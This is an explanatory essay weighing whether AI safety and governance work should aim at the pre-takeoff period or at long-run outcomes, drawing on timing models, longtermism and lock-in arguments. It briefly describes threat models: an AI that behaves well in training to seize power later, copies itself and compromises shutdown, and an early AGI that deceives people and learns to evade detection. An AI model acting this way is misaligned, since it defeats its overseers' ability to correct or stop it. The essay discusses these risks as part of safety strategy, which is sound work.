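# Should AI safety and governance work aim at the period just before takeoff or at long-run outcomes?

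## What does it mean to aim at the period before takeoff, or at the long run?

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. AI governance is the effort to shape how companies and states build and use those systems, through laws, institutions and agreements. Many people in both fields expect AI to become far more powerful, possibly within years, and they have limited money and staff to prepare. Some would concentrate on the months or years just before AI begins to transform the world, when the dangers should be easier to see and AI itself can do much of the protective work. Others would concentrate on what will make the centuries afterwards good or bad, such as who holds power and which values last.

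### The main terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. A system that outperformed people across most kinds of paid work would probably qualify, but AI that mattered about as much as the smartphone would not. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* stresses how large the change has to be and warns that the term may not match what people ordinarily mean by "transformative technologies".

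Much of the debate depends on whether AI will speed up its own development. *Automated AI R&D* means AI systems doing all or nearly all of the work of developing better AI. In a laboratory at this stage, AI systems would choose the experiments, write the code and check one another's results. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI safety in 2024, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that management and review matter here as well as coding, because needing people to do those jobs limits how fast development can go.

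*Takeoff* is the stretch in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In principle, human researchers with ever larger computers could bring it about. An *intelligence explosion* is a takeoff in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Better AI speeds up the research, which yields more and better AI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), explains that such a loop could produce hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year, whereas in hyperbolic growth that factor rises with the quantity, and mathematically the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In real systems, frictions typically slow growth into an S-shaped curve long before then, but nobody yet knows at what point they would slow AI research.

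Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that the research effort AI can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows less than 5% a year. The AI figure multiplies two trends from early 2025: the efficiency of running AI models improved about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run them grew about 2.5-fold. If these trends continue until AI research effort equals human effort, the total will then grow at close to the AI rate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. To illustrate the strain, they note that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed.

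*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An example would be a single system that was far better than the best virologists at virology, the best engineers at engineering, and the best experts in almost every other field. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

*AI takeover*, one of the outcomes people fear most, means AI systems with their own goals permanently taking control from humans. In one version Forethought describes, a system behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. By the time anyone discovers this, it has copied itself widely and compromised the mechanisms for shutting it down.

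*Lock-in* means that a state of affairs, such as a ruling group or a set of values, becomes very hard to reverse. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of a dominant world power that wants to keep one constitution forever. It trains an AI system whose goal is to enforce that constitution and gives the system authority over military and police robots. It also stores copies of the system in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. Past regimes ended partly because founders died and soldiers changed sides, but neither would threaten this regime. MacAskill adds that lock-in need not make change impossible, because the people in charge may be able to change course but never do so.

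The *point of no return* is the moment after which people can no longer do much to change how AI turns out. It may come well before superintelligence. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or a leading AI company. Forethought points out that when superintelligence arrives, it may be impossible to use it to restore the old balance of power, because the group that seized power controls it.

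*Timelines* are estimates of when transformative AI, or automated AI R&D, will arrive. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (August 2025), MacAskill put the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three. Cotra guesses that in the early 2030s AI will beat the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely from a computer. These forecasts are hard to compare directly because they concern different events, but all of them imply a serious chance that the change comes within the working lives of people now in the field.

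The *pre-takeoff window* is the months or years just before takeoff and in its first stage, while people can still influence how it goes. Many authors call it "crunch time". Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the default path might allow about twelve months between automated AI R&D and a superintelligence that could easily take over the world, though she also mentioned six months and two years. The essay *Which questions can't we punt*, about priorities for research on AI strategy, instead uses an "early period" that has already begun. It ends a month or two after the world's capacity for such research reaches 100 times today's level, which by the essay's guess is about five years off. *Long-run outcomes* means how good or bad the world is over the centuries and longer after the transition to advanced AI.

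### When to do the work, and what to aim it at

"Focus on crunch time" can be advice about when to act or about which period to try to improve, where crunch time is the period just before takeoff. A foundation follows the first kind of advice if it saves its money until crunch time, and the second if it spends everything this year on preparing hospitals for a pandemic during crunch time. Neither choice settles the other, though people often argue as if it did. The prospect of cheap, plentiful AI labour is a reason to delay some work, whatever the work is for. The enormous importance of the far future is a reason to aim at long-run outcomes, but it doesn't determine whether to work on them this year.

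Keeping the date and the target apart gives four combinations.

| | Aimed at events in the window | Aimed at long-run outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Work now** | Stockpile protective equipment and vaccines | Negotiate a treaty that will govern space settlement |
| **Work in the window** | Buy AI labour for biodefence | Use AI to negotiate how to divide resources in space |

The two biodefence examples come from Cotra, and both aim at a period in which AI may make it much easier to create dangerous pathogens. She told 80,000 Hours that stockpiles are a prime candidate for work today, because physical infrastructure takes a long time to build and AI may not be much help with it by the time the danger arrives. AI could help more with research. If AI systems become good at biology, a funder could pay for them to detect new pathogens and develop medical countermeasures, doing in months what would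 have taken human teams far longer. When Cotra spoke, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money was going to human salaries. She suggested that in a few years most of it might go to access to AI models or to renting the chips to run them. She also acknowledged a weakness in this plan, which is that AI could become superb at AI research while remaining poor at everything else a funder would want to buy.

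Space settlement is a standard example of a long-run question because early claims might never lapse. Forethought argues that a settled star system may be easy to defend against newcomers, so whoever arrives first could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse see an opportunity to act now because, as of March 2025, they expected governments to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. They noted that the last significant agreement had stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years. A clause requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System might pass without much resistance, since few people in space law are paying attention to the subject.

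*Which questions can't we punt* would instead postpone most work on space governance, arguing that decisions about dividing up galaxies will come only after the early period, when people can draw on far more AI advice. It still allows for some preliminary scoping, concept development and coalition-building. Cotra's suggestion that AI could help rival powers find a bargain fits that schedule better. She said that nobody really wants the destruction an all-out race for space would bring, and that many possible bargains would avoid such a race. She also warned that AI may be less good at negotiation and policy design than at other things at that stage.

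This dispute is almost entirely about timing. The essay says that some of the questions it would postpone may matter more than the ones it would put first. The case for acting now therefore rests mainly on when states will negotiate. If they are about to write rules that will last for decades, waiting means missing the chance to influence those rules, but acting now becomes much less urgent if the talks slip by ten years.

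### Where the two aims coincide, and where they part

For much of this work, the choice of target makes little practical difference. An AI takeover in the period before takeoff would also settle the long run, since by definition humans would not get control back. So would a human dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent. Someone who cares only about the long run therefore has strong reasons to work on what happens in that period.

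In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill argues that an AI takeover would probably not leave the universe empty, because the AI systems would build a civilisation of their own. Calling takeover a long-run disaster therefore requires judging that their civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill thinks anyone willing to make that judgement has no strong reason to refuse similar ones about human futures, such as whether American or Chinese dominance after superintelligence would be better. One could reply that human futures resemble one another far more than any of them resembles a future under AI control, but MacAskill thinks even human futures probably differ enormously in value. If he is right, preventing takeover is one of several long-run projects, and the others need their own arguments.

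The two aims differ once a world has avoided takeover. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) separates "surviving", which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from "flourishing", which means the quality of the future that survivors get. A world could survive and still go badly. Its rulers might design each new generation, human or artificial, to approve of them, so that they never needed to use force. Such a world might also create vast numbers of digital minds that can suffer and give them no protection. MacAskill also considers a future that is wonderful by present standards but far short of what people could have achieved. He expects such failures to attract little attention, partly because nobody living in that future would notice an emergency.

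Work can also matter a great deal in the period before takeoff but little in the long run. A wave of AI-assisted attacks on power grids could do terrible damage in that period, and finding and patching the flaws beforehand would be well worth the money. But if societies recovered within a decade and kept their institutions, the attacks might have little effect on the following centuries. A funder focused on the period before takeoff would put this work near the top of its list, while one focused on the long run might rank it below work on a clause in a space treaty.

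As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, although Genewein and colleagues judge that the automation of AI research has only just begun. If the period just before takeoff is a few years away or less, work with a long lead time has to start now to be ready, and people who planned to wait have little time left to work out what they would do when that period begins.

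## Is an hour of work worth more now or close to the danger?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord expected people to work for decades on reducing existential risks, which are dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He described five effects that make an hour of this work worth more or less depending on when someone does it. Of these, nearsightedness is a reason to wait, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth are reasons to start early.

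### Ord's five effects

*Nearsightedness* means that the further off a danger is, the less people can tell about its form, its likelihood and what would help. Ord imagines a researcher who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that another risk was greater, or that a different part of the AI problem mattered more. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or regulation might have been a better use of her time. In any of these cases she would have achieved more by working later, when she knew more. Ord doesn't blame her for not foreseeing this, but he thinks she left herself needlessly exposed to bad luck.

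*Course setting* means working out whether an effort is heading in the right direction, and changing direction if it isn't. Suppose a movement trains specialists in one risk when it needs people who can move between risks. Each year adds more people with the wrong training, so noticing the mistake in year two is worth much more than noticing it in year twenty. Ord counted his own essay as course setting.

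*Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do, such as an organisation becoming more efficient or less likely to collapse. Someone who is going to take a degree should usually take it early, because that leaves more years to use it.

*Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested at a few percent a year above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can grow faster because some recruits recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also warned that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or fall apart, and that growth levels off once the people who are easiest to reach have joined.

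*Serial depth* matters when work has many steps and each must wait for the one before. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If preventing a disaster takes research of this kind, hiring more people at the last minute won't make up for the lost years. Ord felt least certain about this effect. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, which is a reason to start research somewhat early, but hardly decades early.

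Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it could easily address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would do, and because later researchers will have better tools. He thought it equally plausible that early work on growth or course setting produces ten times as much value. If both guesses use the same baseline, how an early hour is used could change its value a hundredfold. He therefore advised starting with movement building and course setting, then accumulating flexible resources such as money and influence, and leaving most of the specialist technical work until last. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or gives the field academic standing, because such research also helps with course setting and growth.

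There was no data behind either guess, and Ord said that quantitative models might improve on his reasoning.

### The same effects with less time left

When Ord was writing, he thought most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. By July 2026, in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

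A shorter timeline weakens the case for growth more than anything else in the argument. Suppose a movement grows by 20% a year. One unit of effort becomes about a hundred in 25 years, which fits both Ord's guess about movement building and the time he thought was left. It becomes only about six in ten years, and two and a half in five. A tenfold return takes nearly 13 years.

Self-improvement also becomes less valuable as the danger gets closer. A four-year degree leaves 26 years of use if the danger is 30 years away, but only one year if it is five years away. Course setting loses less of its value if it can be done quickly. A month spent checking a plan is still worthwhile if it redirects four years of work, although nobody will have time to correct the course repeatedly.

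Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to delay work than it was in 2014. Safety researchers then had to guess what kind of system would be dangerous, whereas researchers today can run experiments on systems that already do part of the work of AI research. The tenfold penalty on early specific research was a guess about work done decades ahead, so there is little reason to apply it in full to work done five years ahead. Some penalty still applies because the most dangerous systems may differ from current ones in important ways.

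With less time left, Ord's own reasoning favours specific research much more than it did when he wrote. Recruitment can still be worthwhile, though. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* still says that an hour of good field-building (developing talent and infrastructure for AI safety) can enable many hours of direct work. It also describes field-building as badly neglected, because many qualified people choose direct work. But the benefits now have to come quickly. Persuading an experienced engineer to join a safety team this year could help well before 2031, while a programme for schoolchildren probably could not.

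The time remaining now limits how much research anyone can attempt when each step depends on the last. A twelve-year project of this kind was feasible in 2014, but one started today may not finish in time. A four-year project may still be feasible if it starts soon.

### Preparing for an early arrival

Ord's argument treats the date as roughly known. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, examined what changes when the date is uncertain. If AI arrives early, only the people working now can prepare for it, but if it arrives late, many others will have had time to help. Extra work on a problem usually achieves less when many people have already worked on it, so an hour spent on the early scenario may do more good even if that scenario is less likely.

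Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as the 20 years after he wrote, to 2035, and "later" as the 50 years after that. He assumed that nobody has much idea how hard AI safety is, so it might take a hundred researcher-years or a million. Each doubling of the total work then adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Because the chance rises with the logarithm of total work, one extra unit adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will do before they need a solution. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 helps ten times as much as going from 1,000 to 1,001.

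He compared the value v of an extra unit of work on the soon problem (S) and on the later problem (L) as follows:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, and n accounts for nearsightedness by measuring how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute. The median view was that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work on early arrival was 1.5 times as relevant, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an hour of work on the less likely early scenario was worth about three times as much as an hour on the late one.

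This calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. He therefore built another model at the opposite extreme, in which work on each problem grows exponentially and a 1% increase today leaves the total permanently 1% higher. A 1% increase adds the same amount to the logarithm of the total whenever the deadline falls, so the comparison depends only on the ratio of probabilities and the ratio of past work. Past work matters because a unit of effort is a larger percentage increase where people have done less. By the median estimate, the later problem had received three times as much work. Multiplying the probability ratio of 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66 as the value of work on the earlier scenario relative to the later one, so in this model work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable.

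Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and leaned weakly towards more work on early arrival. The individual estimates varied so much that neither model's number deserves much trust. The model without growth gives 0.12 with the lowest answer to every question and about 150 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion.

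The probabilities have also changed. MacAskill's forecast of over one in three for an intelligence explosion by 2035 makes early arrival at least half as likely as late arrival. With the other 2015 medians unchanged, the two models now give 7.5 and 1.5, so both favour preparing for early arrival. Those medians are also out of date, because far more money and attention now go to near-term scenarios. Even so, if early arrival is half as likely and the relevance estimate is unchanged, the model without growth favours the early scenario as long as a later arrival would receive at least a third more work in total. That much extra work seems likely, because there would be more years in which to do it.

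Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would neglect early scenarios partly because nobody likes to look silly. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an early scenario will probably see the date pass without incident, and others will then say that the danger was never real. According to Wiblin's summary of the 2026 interview, Ord agrees that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he wants a balanced portfolio.

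The same question is simpler for money, because a funder can save it. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, presents a quantitative model of the kind Ord had hoped for. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on gaining influence over how companies develop AI, and invests the rest. The chance of a good outcome rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so more preparation helps little at first, then a great deal, then little again.

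In most versions of the model, the best plan spends between 5% and 35% of the capital each year. Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was 3% or less when they wrote. The highest rate applies when safety is hard and the median arrival date is 2030. If safety is equally hard but the median date is 2050, the best rate this decade falls to around 5%, because the funder does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, where additional work helps most. The model also allows for a final period in which the funder knows that AGI is close and can spend its reserves. Including this period greatly improves the outcome and also raises the best rate of spending beforehand. A funder can therefore keep a reserve for the period just before takeoff and still spend faster now.

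These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. In the model that accompanies *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate stays at or below 5% a year even with an aggressive timeline. The essay says that this model is wrong, though perhaps still useful. Shorter timelines favour faster spending in both models, but the size of the increase differs.

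### Is it worth giving up a year now to get time later?

So far the date has been something to predict, but people can also affect it. If time near the danger is much more valuable than time now, it might make sense to give up some time now to get more time near the danger.

In a post on crunch time in *Slowing AI* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman gives several reasons to think that time near the danger is more valuable. More powerful models will help with technical safety research. Researchers will know better what the most dangerous systems look like, and people working on strategy will see their situation more clearly. Governments and companies will be more aware of the risk and trying to act on it, and the field of AI safety will be larger. Companies will also be able to take on the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a particular model safe, which they can't do before that model exists.

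Some of the changes Stein-Perlman lists would make the work harder. More people will be trying to influence AI, so each of them may count for less, and the world may be changing too fast for anyone to follow. Many of the benefits also depend on people realising that powerful AI is near. If a government thinks it is twenty years away, it won't use the last year any better than the ones before. Stein-Perlman concludes that crunch time is roughly more valuable than the time before it, but he says how much more is unclear and depends on the goal.

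An exchange from 2023 shows how much depends on that size. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, argues that people who see a serious chance of catastrophe from AI should regard speeding up its development as obviously bad. It also criticizes the idea that developers should draw out the abilities of existing systems promptly, to prevent an "overhang" of unused ability from building up and later surprising the world. The essay attributes this idea to Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, who replied in a comment with a simple calculation.

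Suppose someone's work makes AI a year more advanced today than it would have been. Dangerous systems might then arrive only half a year sooner, because progress also depends on things that are harder to speed up, such as raising investment, obtaining computing power, training people and building products. The world loses a year at today's level of AI and regains half a year at a higher level. If a year at the higher level is worth twice as much as a year at today's level, the loss and the gain cancel out.

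If the world regains a fraction *f* of the lost year and later time is worth *m* times as much as time now, the net gain is *f* × *m* − 1 present-day years. Speeding up is worthwhile only if *m* is greater than 1/*f*.

| Value of later time (*m*) | Regain a quarter of a year | Regain half a year | Regain three quarters of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 times | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
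| 5 times | +0.25 | +1.5 | +2.75 |
| 10 times | +1.5 | +4 | +6.5 |

Christiano thought that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe. He thought the average difference was smaller, so he didn't apply that figure to the whole year, which would have strongly favored speeding up. He believed faster progress had probably changed from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and that by 2023 the regained time made up for much of the harm but not all of it. He also thought it fairly likely that he would later decide faster progress in 2023 had helped after all.

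The fraction regained is just as uncertain. The Conjecture essay argues that a small early advance can compound and bring catastrophe forward by much more than people expect. A commenter objected that if ability grows by the same percentage every year, a jump worth one year of progress brings every later milestone forward by exactly one year. The loss is then only that year, but none of it is regained, so *f* is zero and speeding up is a pure loss no matter how valuable later time is. Christiano's half-year therefore depends entirely on the slow processes he named, and he offered it as a plausible example without measuring it.

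Speeding up AI also becomes a worse trade as the danger approaches. An early year may be worth little compared with a later one when the danger is far off, but when it is two years off, the present year is already one of the valuable ones, so *m* is close to 1. The slow processes also have less time to hold progress back and return some of what was lost. Christiano himself said that if catastrophically risky AI was very close, faster progress could do significant net harm. Someone could therefore accept his reasoning about 2015 and still oppose speeding up AI in 2026.

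### Working before the endgame

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, rejects two conclusions that people draw from the value of late work. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023), he defines endgame safety as the work people do at the very last moment, when developers have or almost have AI that could get irreversibly out of control. Some of this work is unavoidable, because nobody can check a dangerous system's source code for bugs before the code exists.

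Byrnes says that none of this is a reason to hurry. The endgame will come sooner or later, and researchers can do the endgame work then. Bringing it forward by several years is like putting all the safety researchers into hibernation for those years, when they could have spent the time working and still done the endgame work later. Christiano's calculation gives one possible reply, since a hurried world might regain some of the lost time in the endgame. Byrnes considers a version of that reply and finds it fragile, because it requires guessing which obstacles people will meet first in AI development and in safety research.

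Byrnes also rejects the argument that researchers should save their effort for the endgame because they will know more by then. They will know more, but if they take too long, someone less careful may deploy a dangerous system first. Conceptual research may take years, and new ideas then take more years to win people over. He cites evolution and plate tectonics, which became widely accepted only as the holdouts died and a new generation replaced them. Building complex tools and training new staff also take time. Early safety findings can influence which kind of AI people build, whereas a safer design found late in the race would have trouble catching up.

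Researchers may also see a problem without knowing how to fix it. Byrnes imagines a researcher with an early version of AGI that reliably deceives people. An attempt to fix the deception might only teach the system to avoid getting caught. The solution might be to abandon the approach and start again, but by then there would be no time. Good late work therefore depends partly on having looked at alternatives earlier, even though nearsightedness means that some of them will turn out to be irrelevant.

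A commenter on the post made the best case for an earlier endgame. Suppose three companies have the most powerful models and one of them concentrates on safety. If AI systems took over research now, perhaps a third of it would go to safety. Two years later there might be eight such companies, and safety's share might have fallen to an eighth. The commenter acknowledged that this assumes a lot, including that the AI systems could do useful safety research and wouldn't themselves be dangerous. The total amount of safety research matters as well as its share, because an eighth of a much larger research effort could exceed a third of a small one.

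Whether cheap AI labour would make up for the shortage of time depends on how much of the research can be done in parallel. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, examines this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it brings in, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI research has the same kind of limit, since some experiments need the results of earlier steps, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training, but he still expects a limit on how many can be useful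 at once.

His argument is about how fast AI itself would advance, but the same limits would apply to safety research. If they slowed both equally, safety researchers would have more calendar time and the rush Byrnes fears would be less severe. The bad case is that AI development divides easily among a million AI researchers while the hardest safety questions still have to be worked through one step at a time. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how far AI research can be divided up. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Running the same test on a safety problem would show whether the two kinds of research differ in this way.

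In early 2023 Byrnes doubted that the endgame had already begun, but he thought it was hard to be very confident and wanted some people to plan for the possibility. Those people can't rely on better tools or clearer evidence arriving later, so they need work that would be useful with today's systems.

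## What is the case for aiming at long-run outcomes?

The best-known case for aiming at the far future comes from moral philosophy. It applies to charity and government in general, and AI is its most important example. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define *strong longtermism* as the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its impact on the far future, roughly everything more than a hundred years away. They make this claim only for the most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money or which career someone chooses.

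### The argument for strong longtermism

The argument starts with the number of people who may live in the future. Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) suppose that humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, with ten billion lives in each century. The expected number of future people is then 100 trillion, or 10^14. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is far higher, at 10^24, because people might settle other star systems or create conscious digital minds. An expected number is an average weighted by probability, so even a small chance of an enormous population greatly raises it. Greaves and MacAskill repeat their calculations with 10^18 and 10^14 for readers who distrust such scenarios.

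The next premise is that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley think that saving two people from torture in a hundred years is clearly better than saving one person from it in ten years, if nothing else depends on the choice. The argument depends heavily on this premise. If welfare counted 1% less for each year of delay, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and the huge numbers of future lives would stop mattering. Greaves and MacAskill say that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists on discounting, 38% agreed with the philosophers.

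The case also requires that people can affect the far future in ways they can predict. Greaves and MacAskill look for *persistent states*, which tend to last for a very long time once the world enters them. The companion chapter compares the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such state, and rule by a superintelligent AI system could be another. If people can change the odds that the world enters a good state or a bad one, the effect would last.

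Greaves and MacAskill compare insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000 (0.025 lives per $100), with three ways of changing those odds.

| Expected lives saved per $100 | If 10^14 people are to come | If 10^18 | If 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

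With the smallest population, only the AI work beats bednets, so the most cautious version of the argument depends entirely on AI, where the evidence is weakest. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe within a century is at least 0.1%, and that a billion dollars of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard data supports these figures. If both were 0.001%, $100 would save only 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They consider such low figures unreasonable but accept that others disagree.

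More money goes to AI safety now than in 2021, so an extra dollar probably achieves less than it did then. But even on the smallest population estimate, the return on AI safety spending would have to fall by a factor of 4,000 to match the return on spending on bednets.

The AI case also depends less on contested ethics than the case for preventing extinction does. Some philosophers think it is good to make people happy but not good in itself to create happy people. On that view, extinction deprives no future person of anything, because those people never exist. But a takeover or a permanent dictatorship could leave a vast population living badly, which is bad on nearly every moral view.

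### The chance of surviving and the value of what follows

A simple formula separates two ways of improving the long run:

expected value of the future = chance of avoiding AI takeover × value of the future if takeover is avoided

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Phil Trammell, calls the first factor Surviving (*S*) and the second Flourishing (*F*). Their *S* also covers extinction and any other catastrophe this century that would make the future nearly worthless. *F* has a maximum of 1, which represents roughly the best future people could feasibly reach. The formula leaves out futures in which takeover happens, on the assumption that their value is close to zero.

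MacAskill's own views are close to *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, which make the future worth 0.08. If a grant could raise either factor by one percentage point, raising *S* would bring the total to 0.081, while raising *F* would bring it to 0.088, a gain eight times as large. Increasing *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival, according to Forethought's introduction to the series.

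Now suppose that the same grant would cut the risk of takeover by two points if spent on technical safety research, but would raise *F* by only a tenth of a point if spent on rules for governing space, because many governments would have to agree. The research would bring the total to 0.082 and the rules would bring it to 0.0808, so preventing takeover would do two and a half times as much good. Preventing takeover is the better choice when it moves *S* by more than *S*/*F* times as many points as the alternative moves *F*. With MacAskill's numbers, that ratio is 8. For someone who puts *S* at 0.65 and *F* at 0.5, it is only 1.3, so preventing takeover is better even if it moves *S* by only slightly more than 1.3 times as many points.

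MacAskill regards the difficulty of raising *F* as the strongest argument against his position. A single company or foundation can pay for alignment research or stockpile protective equipment, but it can't give digital minds legal rights or write space law alone. Work on *F* may also take too long to produce results. But he and Trammell guess that it is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival. They calculate that Americans' ordinary willingness to pay for safety would justify spending over a trillion dollars to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all, even if the risk fell by only a tenth of a percentage point. Hardly anyone has a similar personal stake in how people use distant galaxies. As they acknowledge, though, people's stake in their own survival may also make work on survival easier, because campaigners only have to show that the danger is real.

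Preventing a catastrophe may also be worth less than one would estimate from the average *F*, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run. MacAskill and Trammell give an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and an *F* of 1%, so the average *F* is 10%. But if someone's work turns out to have prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, and the expected *F* falls to 1.9%, about a fifth of the average.

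The assumption that a future under AI control has no value also matters, because the AI systems might build a civilisation of their own. If that future would have value *T*, each point added to *S* gains *F* − *T* instead of *F*. With *F* at 0.1, the value of preventing takeover would halve if *T* were 0.05 and double if *T* were −0.1 because the future was full of suffering.

### Why survival might capture so little of the possible value

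The case for working on *F* depends on *F* being low. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, defines a eutopia as a future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and a mostly great future as one with at least 50%. It concludes that few of the futures people might drift into, without a serious shared effort to find the best one, would be even mostly great.

One model in the essay treats the future's value as a product of several factors, so a bad result on one reduces the value of good results on the others. If there are ten factors, such as how society treats digital minds and how it uses the resources of space, a future that scores 80% on each achieves only 11% of the possible value. A forum critique, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, considers hundreds of factors, in which case an average future might fall short of the best by something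 like a factor of 10^20. Work on flourishing would then be astronomically more important than work on survival, however hard it was. The result depends on how many independent factors there are, and nobody knows how to count them, so an *F* of 10% is a judgement about ethics more than an estimate from evidence.

An outcome that would rarely happen by chance can be likely if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers tried to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses this example to argue that a great future isn't necessarily very unlikely, even if few possible futures would be great. People might come to agree on what is good and act on it, or a minority who understood it might bargain with everyone else. MacAskill thinks neither is likely by default. He worries more that people won't care what is right than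 that they won't know, as with factory farming, where the facts about animal suffering are easy to find but most people ignore them.

### How effects could last

Most of what people do has no predictable effect a century later. Greaves and MacAskill take seriously the possibility that this is true of every action, and that expected effects shrink too fast for the far future to matter. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have supported the violent spread of Christianity, with no idea that the scientific revolution would matter far more. People today may be making equally large mistakes.

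The main reply is that advanced AI could make some effects last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The institution would need to preserve those values, stay loyal to them and survive outside threats.

A written constitution is short, and later readers disagree about what it means. An institution with AGI could instead preserve a whole mind, either an AI system or a digital copy of a human brain, and ask it about situations the founders never imagined. Error-correcting codes can keep the digital record of that mind exact almost indefinitely.

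Staying loyal is harder, because the AI systems running the institution have to keep learning, and learning may change their values. The institution could reload the original system to check for drift, as in MacAskill's example of the permanent constitution. It could also brief several fresh copies differently and have them debate important decisions. Or it could take a majority vote among many systems with different experiences, so that random changes in individual systems would cancel out. At the extreme, it could forbid any philosophical thinking that might lead its systems to new values.

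An institution that dominated the world could build a far larger number of loyal AI systems than its opponents had, and monitor those opponents with few resources. Natural disasters large enough to threaten civilisation mostly do so by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun for a few years, and AI systems with other sources of energy could survive that. Finnveden and colleagues think the main remaining limits on how long such an institution could last are powerful aliens and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

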